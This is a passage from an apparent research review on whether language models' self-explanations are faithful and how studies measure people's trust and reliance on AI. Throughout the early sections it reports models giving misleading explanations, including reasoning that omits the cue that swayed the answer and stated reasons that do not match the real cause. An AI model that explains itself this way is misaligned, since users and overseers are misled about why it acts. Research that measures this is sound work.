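These results may overstate how much the models leave out. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and took a side would match it about half the time. Answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Matches were rarer when cues came from tools. If those cues had less influence, more of the matches would be accidental. In an accidental match, the model didn't decide to follow the cue, so there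 was no such decision for its reasoning to report.

Gema and colleagues also found that seeing the reasoning helped only slightly when another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. With the reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna ranked an answer that followed the cue as more tailored than one that didn't about 71–73% of the time (chance is 50%). With only the conversation and the answer, it did one or two percentage points worse on cues in the user's message and not detectably worse on cues from tools.

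### What the cue test misses

Step 3 discards every case in which a cue influences the model without changing its answer. Suppose a professor's opinion raises the probability of C from 5% to 40%, but B remains the most likely answer at 45%. The test doesn't count this large effect. It also excludes a cue that supports the answer the model would have given anyway, though such a cue might make the model check its work less carefully. As models improve, planted cues mislead fewer of them, so the test has fewer cases to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem.

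On the other hand, step 3 can include cases where the cue did nothing. Any change to a prompt can change the answer, and some new answers will match the option the cue points to by chance.

A model may also leave out a cue because explanations are short. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test wrongly counts such incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They sampled 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a set of a given size mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance for a set of 16 was close to 90% on Gemma-3-4B but below 50% on two small Llama models. When the cue was in metadata or formatting, sampling more explanations hardly raised the chance.

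They interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but it would happen anyway. If each explanation mentions the cue with probability p, the chance that at least one of k does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1 and k = 16, that is 81%, but someone who reads a single explanation still has a 90% chance of not learning about the cue.

Their other argument is stronger. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the cue. Let c be reasoning written without the cue, and c_h reasoning written with the cue but not mentioning it. If p(x, c) is the probability the model gives to the cued answer after reading x and c, then the cue has two effects:

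direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

They measure the indirect effect by removing the cue from the question but keeping the reasoning it influenced. With the professor cue, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning helped produce the answer, even when it seemed not to mention the cue. But their automated judge recognised only 31% of the mentions of the cue, so some reasoning that seemed not to mention the professor may have done so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes a related approach, inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what the model writes next.

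This matters to researchers who want to know whether a model's reasoning affects its answer, but it is less reassuring for users. A model could write a one-sided case for C because a professor favours C, and then choose C because of what it wrote. The user would see the argument that led to the answer, but not why it was one-sided.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Another test, which Pando also uses, is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the predictors were language models. They saw another model's answer about, say, one patient, with or without its explanation, and had to predict its answer about a similar patient. The score is

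(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed. It ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models.

Most of this benefit doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score for GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

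*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly in response to real users' prompts rather than questions from tidy datasets. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looked for something unexpected. The investigator then edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred in new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

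Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. A predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations.

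The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| + natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
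| + sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. In models with planted quirks, these tools often reveal something that stands out because it is absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know that it is the cause. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included this information for only 3 of 479 true claims.

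The models' own explanations did no better. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour, and the replies didn't help any of five predictors. The researchers then trained the models on the investigator's reports. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. This result is less encouraging than the one from the tidy datasets, perhaps because unusual behaviour in long conversations is harder to explain than a yes-or-no judgement about a patient.

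Visible reasoning can also be wrong without a planted cue. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its reasoning it gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run the model could test the edit directly, so doing well on these claims is useful only as a proxy for doing well on harder questions that no simple edit can settle. The predictors could read the model's activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the best achievable score under that restriction. All three tools read activations, so the result may not extend to methods that trace how a model computes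 its answer.

### The same form of text can help or harm

Natural explanations are rarely labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Pando's are, because Zhong and colleagues trained some of its models to state their true rule and others to state a false one based on entirely different fields. Both kinds of explanation have the same form, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The table compares how well the reader, a pair of language models, did when given ten decisions with and without these explanations.

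| What the models learned to give | Decisions predicted without explanations (%) | With explanations (%) | Fields identified without explanations (F1, %) | With explanations (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations | 73.0 | 81.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 |
| Misleading explanations | 75.0 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 56.2 |

The gain from faithful explanations is clear. The loss of 1.9 points from misleading ones is within the margin of error, but the reader named fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance, which suggests that it was misled. The ten decisions may have limited the damage by giving the reader something to check the explanations against. A person who asks one question and reads one explanation has no other decisions to check it against.

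Taken at face value, these figures imply that a reader who can't tell faithful explanations from misleading ones would still gain on average if more than about 18% of explanations were faithful (1.9 / (8.8 + 1.9)). But if untrustworthy models are the ones that give misleading explanations, the reader would do worst on the models that explanations are supposed to expose, and the average would not show this.

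### Signs of faithfulness in the text

Training can teach a model to mention a cue without making its explanations more honest. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reproduces instructions for rewriting reasoning so that it refers to a cue briefly and naturally. A model trained on such text could learn to mention cues whether or not they affect its answers. Something similar happened to the smaller Qwen model after Karvonen and colleagues trained it to explain itself. When users gave their own opinion on a moral dispute, the model attributed its verdict to that opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of cases where it had not, so the mention gave readers almost no indication of whether the opinion had mattered.

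The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning is less faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer. Young found no consistent relationship, but compared typical lengths across models, which doesn't show whether length and faithfulness are related within a model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides preliminary evidence that explanations tend to be more useful for prediction when the model expresses more confidence in its answer. But the trained explanations that misled strong predictors were also confident and specific, so neither quality is a reliable sign of a useful explanation.

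The topic of a question may be a better clue to whether a model's explanation is reliable than the explanation's style. Self-explanations removed 42.8% of prediction errors on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. This difference is a reason to be more cautious on some topics, though it can't identify which explanation is false.

No feature of the text has yet proved reliable for telling faithful explanations from misleading ones, and in Pando there may be no such feature, since both kinds name fields and values in the same way. Testing the model's behaviour can separate them. If a model's explanation for answering "yes" is that logging was off, someone can turn logging on, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. One unchanged answer wouldn't disprove the explanation, because another part of the rule might be enough to produce a "yes", but repeated failures to change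 the answer would be strong evidence against it. This doesn't work when no clean experiment exists, for example when the explanation is that the model didn't suspect it was being tested.

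## Measuring whether people's trust is deserved

People may trust right and wrong answers alike if nothing in the text of a self-explanation reliably shows whether it is faithful. Researchers have to measure trust to find out, but the usual measures can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

### Questionnaires, acceptance and switching

Most researchers who study trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire, on which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I am confident in the AI", often from 1 to 7. Ratings make sense if trust is an attitude, but people can misread the statements or answer inconsistently. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) gives these problems as reasons to measure reliance instead.

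Researchers measure reliance in two main ways. They either show people the AI's answer and count how often people accept it, or ask people to answer alone first, then show them the AI's answer and count how often they switch to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. People answered alone first in 20 of the studies and had the AI's advice from the start in 4 (some studies used both methods).

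Questionnaires and behavioural measures of trust can give different results. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 people used an assistant for public transport in virtual reality, some with explanations and some without. Explanations significantly raised trust as measured by a questionnaire, but not as measured by behaviour. But the sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

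People can also rely on AI more than their stated trust would suggest. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) found that explanations made people switch to correct advice more often, while their stated trust stayed almost the same (4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them). In the interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily.

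Stated trust and reliance do tend to go together, but only loosely. *Show me the evidence* (2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* both report a fact-checking study in which people with higher questionnaire scores followed the AI's advice more often. The scores explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People with lower scores made more use of the underlying evidence, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A count of accepted answers would miss that kind of caution if the answer passed the check. (The score goes by "subjective trust" in the paper and "subjective reliance" in the thesis, a sign of how loosely researchers use these terms.)

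These measures can show whether trust is deserved only if people also encounter an AI that doesn't deserve it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the AI's quality. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a model with a record of bad advice. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues describe the two models as equally persuasive, so people's moderate reliance on the good model was not due to its quality.

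### Why distrust needs its own scale

The most widely used questionnaire, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Its creators found that ratings of the two sets were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into one score.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) checked this practice with 1,485 people in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one working well and the other failing. The failing chatbot said that the sky is brown, for example, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, so each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other. A statistical model that treated them as two factors fitted the ratings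 better than a one-factor model, with a comparative fit index of 0.952 versus 0.887, where 1 is perfect. On another common index, even the two-factor model missed the usual standard.

The questionnaire's wording might explain some of this. All the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread or skip negative statements, which can create a second factor by itself. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust.

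A single score can hide an important difference between people. Someone who knows nothing about a system might answer "not at all" to every statement, so she averages 1 for trust and 1 for distrust. With the distrust ratings reversed (1 becomes 7), her overall score is (7 × 1 + 5 × 7)/12 = 3.5. An experienced user who relies on the system for some jobs and watches it closely on others might average 4 for trust and 5.2 for distrust. His overall score is (7 × 4 + 5 × 2.8)/12, which is also 3.5.

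The difference between distrust and a lack of trust matters for explanations because one of their purposes is to warn people. Visser and colleagues argue that lower trust isn't enough to prevent over-reliance, since people who trust a system less will rely on it less even when it's right. They need to recognise reasons not to rely on it in a particular case. An explanation that shows a classifier using snow to identify wolves should therefore produce distrust, but a trust scale alone might not distinguish people who have seen the flaw from people who are merely unsure.

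Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings for the trust and distrust statements separately, without reversing any. Their good chatbot scored 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and their bad one scored 2.00 and 4.81. These chatbots were about as easy to tell apart as chatbots can be, so the result doesn't show that the questionnaire would detect people's reaction to a subtle flaw.

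Researchers also need to be clear about whether people are rating the model or its explanation. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed 21 experiments, 17 of which involved explanations. Researchers asked how trustworthy the model was in 15 of the 21, but how trustworthy the explanation was in only 3 of the 17. Someone who finds an explanation unconvincing may still trust the model, so one question can't capture both opinions.

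### Switching when the AI is right and refusing when it is wrong

For studies in which people answer both before and after advice, Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI / cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Both ratios would be 1 for someone who always knew when to follow the AI. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement.

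Schemmer and colleagues applied the ratios to an experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw LIME's highlights of the words that influenced it. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but the change was not significant.

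People without highlights kept their first answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 70.4% of the time when it was right. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but this is doubtful because people seldom switched even when the advice was right.

With highlights, people switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31%, which is a little more selective. The accuracy results give this reading some support, since accuracy rose 2.5 percentage points after advice with highlights and fell 1.6 points after advice without them, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

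The two ratios therefore need to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. We would expect this pattern if examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

The ratios have two other weaknesses. First, they compare different kinds of cases. People whose first answer was wrong may have been less sure of it, and so more willing to switch regardless of what they thought of the advice. Second, asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer changes the task. It may make them less likely to over-rely on the AI, or more attached to their first answer, so the results may not apply to people who see the AI's answer immediately, as chatbot users usually do.

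### Separating discrimination from response bias

A person can accept more correct answers either because she has become better at recognising them or because she has started accepting nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two possibilities. Let H be the share of correct answers that people accept and F the share of incorrect answers that they accept. Then

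d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the model behind these formulas as it applies to decision aids. The model assumes that each answer gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right. The impressions of correct and incorrect answers form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and the person accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and is zero for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold. It is negative if the person leans towards accepting answers and positive if they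 lean towards rejecting them.

For example, someone who accepts 84% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. Someone who accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones also has a d′ of 1, but a c of 0. They are equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but the first person is more willing to accept an answer.

The same formulas work for trust in whole models if H is the share of sound models that people accept and F is the share of flawed models they accept. The husky experiment gives an F but no H, because the students never saw a sound classifier.

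Researchers who calculate d′ for each person soon get rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers judged, so someone who accepts all four correct answers gets an H of 4.5/5 = 0.9. Pooling everyone's judgements avoids the infinities but can understate discrimination. If two people each have a d′ of 1, one with a c of −1 and the other with a c of +1, their pooled judgements give a d′ of only 0.62.

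### Five kinds of explanation for hard exam questions

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, shows what these measures can add. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer, so they recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

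The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the model's answer. The second also saw its full reasoning, and the third saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning. For the other two groups, a different model wrote an explanation afterwards. One group's explanation argued only for the answer, even when it was wrong, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

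The table gives the reported acceptance rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted, H (%) | Incorrect answers accepted, F (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
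| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

For the two-sided explanation, d′ is 0.459 − (−0.078) = 0.54. All five values are low. A person with a d′ of 0.57 and no bias would judge only about 61% of the answers correctly.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They say it was the only condition in which people accepted more correct answers and rejected more incorrect ones than people who saw no explanation. Their own figures contradict this, because the reasoning summary and the full reasoning also raised H and lowered F, although the full reasoning lowered F by only 0.2 points. Full reasoning also had the highest d′ in the table and tied with the two-sided explanation for the highest accuracy, at 60.4%.

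They also describe reasoning and one-sided justifications as persuasive but not informative, although the one-sided justification increased acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. If it had been purely persuasive, d′ would have stayed near 0.16.

The two-sided explanation raised d′ while leaving c almost unchanged, whereas full reasoning and the one-sided justification also made people noticeably readier to accept answers. That extra readiness was a disadvantage because half the answers were wrong and people were rewarded equally for spotting right and wrong ones.

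All of these differences could be due to chance. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, and the researchers report no significance tests. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in d′ would be roughly −0.1 to 0.9 for both full reasoning and the two-sided explanation. But each person made eight judgements, and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so the judgements weren't independent and the true uncertainty could be greater.

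The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups fit 24 people, not 25. The reported precision and recall imply that people accepted about 55% of wrong answers with full reasoning and 53% with the answer only, which reverses the 0.2-point gap. But the d′ values for these two groups are nearly the same as before (0.58 and 0.19), so the case against the researchers' claim doesn't depend on that gap.

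People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. The one-sided justification was rated highest, with 83.0% of responses saying it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it afterwards. Full reasoning was rated lowest, at 56.5%. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The reported rates imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the cases where people found the reasoning helpful and 44% of the cases where they didn't. People therefore relied on how helpful the reasoning seemed more than its weak link to correctness justified.

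Explanations may make people who know the subject worse at judging an AI's answers. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation, but 63.6% with full reasoning and 61.5% with arguments for and against. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem did better with these explanations (58.9% and 56.7%) than without one (46.7%). Few participants are likely to have known the answers to such hard problems, so the first comparison is especially uncertain.

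### Why a rate of false trust can mislead

Palod and colleagues also report a measure they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are correct, then

false trust = F(1 − a) / [F(1 − a) + H·a]

With full reasoning and half the answers correct, false trust is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.375), or about 42%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would fall to 0.027/(0.027 + 0.7125), or under 4%, even though people would be no better at spotting errors. Even a person who decided by tossing a coin would then have a false trust of 5%.

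A user of a particular AI would want to know this share, because it's the chance that an answer she has accepted is wrong. It can't be used to compare people's judgement across studies in which the AI's accuracy differs, but comparisons within a single study are fair. The researchers' main message is that reasoning and justifications increased false trust, but in their results false trust was highest without any explanation (47.3%) and lower in all four other conditions (40.9% to 43.9%). They attribute the 47.3% figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subject.

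Scores for "appropriate reliance" have a similar weakness. They measure the share of cases in which people follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so if the AI is usually right, people can raise their score by following it more often without thinking any harder. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

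### Counting what mistakes cost

Whether a lean towards acceptance is a mistake depends on how good the AI is and on what's at stake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows with a signal-detection model that accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when it is less accurate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold when someone is checking work for errors. Applied to accepting answers, it says to accept when the evidence favours "correct" over "incorrect" by a ratio of at least

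β* = [(1 − a)/a] × [(value of rejecting a wrong answer + cost of accepting one) / (value of accepting a right answer + cost of rejecting one)]

In the exam study, both factors were 1, so the best c was 0 and all five groups were too ready to accept. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the stakes stayed equal, β* would be 1/19, and people should accept an answer unless they had strong evidence against it. If wrongly accepting an answer were also 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and correct decisions earned no reward, β* would return to 1.

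*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes the stakes of a decision in its measure of reliance. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60 and are right about 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right 23 times and the person 17 times. These disagreements are of two recognisable kinds. The AI is right in 20 of the 25 disagreements of the first kind, but in only 3 of the 15 of the second. The person follows the AI in 30 disagreements and ends up with 75 right answers in total.

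| Decision-maker | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI (better than never following it) | 73 |
| The actual person | 75 |
| Ideal, but has to follow the AI in 30 disagreements | 79 |
| Ideal | 82 |

Combining the two sources well could gain a person at most 82 − 73 = 9 answers. The person loses 82 − 79 = 3 of these, or 33%, by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 79 − 75 = 4, or 44%, by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. These two losses roughly correspond to c and d′, but they are measured in payoffs, so a large deviation from the ideal counts for little if it barely lowers the payoff.

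The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. They suspected that explanations hadn't improved results because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Making people more suspicious in general would therefore have helped little. They needed explanations that helped them see which of the AI's answers were wrong.

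When every question is different, it's hard to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do. In their main analysis, the researchers effectively assumed that this decision-maker would know whether the person or the AI was right on each question. No real person could know that, so the assumption probably exaggerates discrimination loss. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar questions.

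Researchers can count how often people accept the AI's answer or switch to it, but to judge whether people should have done so, they need to know which answers are right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions don't have a right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly names the shorter path, but it has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the AI about distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about. Researchers who test explanations can avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers, but they then learn less about decisions in which people first have to work out what they want.

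## Varying the characteristics of explanations to see which change trust

People tend to trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), though other parts of the paper give 0.194. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038).

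The studies' results also varied widely. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than sampling error. They estimate that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability may therefore be almost unrelated to trust in some settings and moderately correlated with it in others.

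The average correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. If the same people also rated how explainable the system was, someone who liked the system might have given it high marks for both.

It shows even less about whether the trust was warranted. Suppose an explanation changes trust by b points when the model is flawed and by b + d points when the model is sound. If half of all models are sound, the average change is

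b + d/2

One explanation might raise trust by a point whether the model is sound or flawed, so that b = 1 and d = 0. The average change is one point, but people are no better at telling sound models from flawed ones. Another might lower trust in flawed models by a point and raise trust in sound ones by a point, so that b = −1 and d = 2. Users need this second explanation, even though the average change is zero. To estimate d, researchers have to test sound and flawed models (or right and wrong answers), each with and without the explanation.

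Accuracy on a task is a partial substitute for d, since people who trust the right answers should make better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. But they did better than people who had the same kind of predictions without explanations by only 0.09, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. This advantage over predictions alone was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest. Without the high-risk studies, it fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

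Haag also compared types of explanation. The advantage over predictions alone was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the three did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). A lack of data could partly explain this, since the confidence interval for counterfactuals is wide (−0.26 to 0.21). But Haag suggests that explanation type is a coarse variable, since the same type can suit one task and not another.

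Explanation type is also a coarse category because a heatmap looks like feature attribution whether it shows what a model relied on or random patches, and whether it matches or contradicts a doctor's expectations. Haag couldn't test whether the validity of explanations mattered, because too few studies reported it or it varied too little.

### Faithful, random and false explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the faithfulness of explanations and the accuracy of the model in the same experiment. Their 286 participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's answers on the screen. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. (The researchers made the worst one by training it on reversed labels.)

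Some participants saw only a classifier's answers. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. The researchers checked the difference by giving the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original answers at least 97% of the time with the influential words, compared with 72–77% with the random words.

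The table shows participants' average score on a trust questionnaire and the share of opportunities in which they switched to the classifier's answer.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Switched when it was right (%) | Switched when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26 | 6 |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 32 | 36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19 | 17 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33 | 11 |
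| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 27 | 12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19 | 13 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33 | 9 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 17 | 7 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25 | 7 |

Stated trust depended mainly on the classifier's accuracy. Highlights never raised trust, and they lowered it for the classifiers that deserved it more. Both kinds of highlights reduced trust in the 97% accurate classifier, and random highlights also reduced trust in the 76% accurate one. Neither kind made much difference to trust in the 3% accurate classifier, perhaps because people already trusted it so little.

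Faithful highlights also reduced the gap in stated trust between the 97% and 76% classifiers, from 0.4 without highlights to 0.1. If the 76% classifier counts as the flawed model, d is −0.3. With about 32 people in each group, the standard error of d is roughly 0.18, so chance could easily explain the smaller gap.

The behavioural results are more worrying, because people who saw faithful highlights from the 97% classifier switched to its wrong answers 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who saw none, even though they reported less trust. For all three classifiers, the gap between how often people switched to right answers and how often they switched to wrong ones was widest without highlights. However, the 97% classifier made only about one mistake per participant, so those percentages represent roughly 11 people and 2 people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural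 results as ambiguous and highly variable.

They also conclude that faithful explanations can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. Their experiment was an easy test of this. The 3% classifier mislabelled nearly every tweet, and the experiment used only tweets that all the annotators had labelled the same way, so people could see that the classifier was bad without an explanation. A classifier with rare or subtle faults would be a much harder test.

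Random highlights are unfaithful to the model, but they also look senseless, and the drop in trust for the 76% classifier may have been a reaction to that. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest testing explanations that seem meaningful to people but don't match the model.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this by testing false explanations in ordinary prose. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine being reporters and judge headlines suggested by a language model. For some suggestions, they had told the model to give a false explanation. When people ranked several responses side by side, they trusted those with false explanations less than those with ordinary ones. When they rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of response (p = 0.60).

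People usually see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are probably the better guide to what happens in practice. But those ratings already averaged close to 4 out of 5, which left little room for a good explanation to raise them. The ordinary explanations may also have been unfaithful, since nobody checked them against what the model computed. Because a headline isn't right or wrong, the study can't show whether any of the explanations helped people trust the better suggestions.

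### Agreement with what people already know

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) used invented explanations to vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to rate image classifiers, all supposedly 97% accurate, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each explanation had a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. The region was either a sensible place to look, such as the diseased part of a lung, or an irrelevant one. The score was either very high (e.g. 0.95) or very low (e.g. 0.05).

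The researchers also controlled who counted as an expert. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones, and they taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. They taught neither group to read chest X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do.

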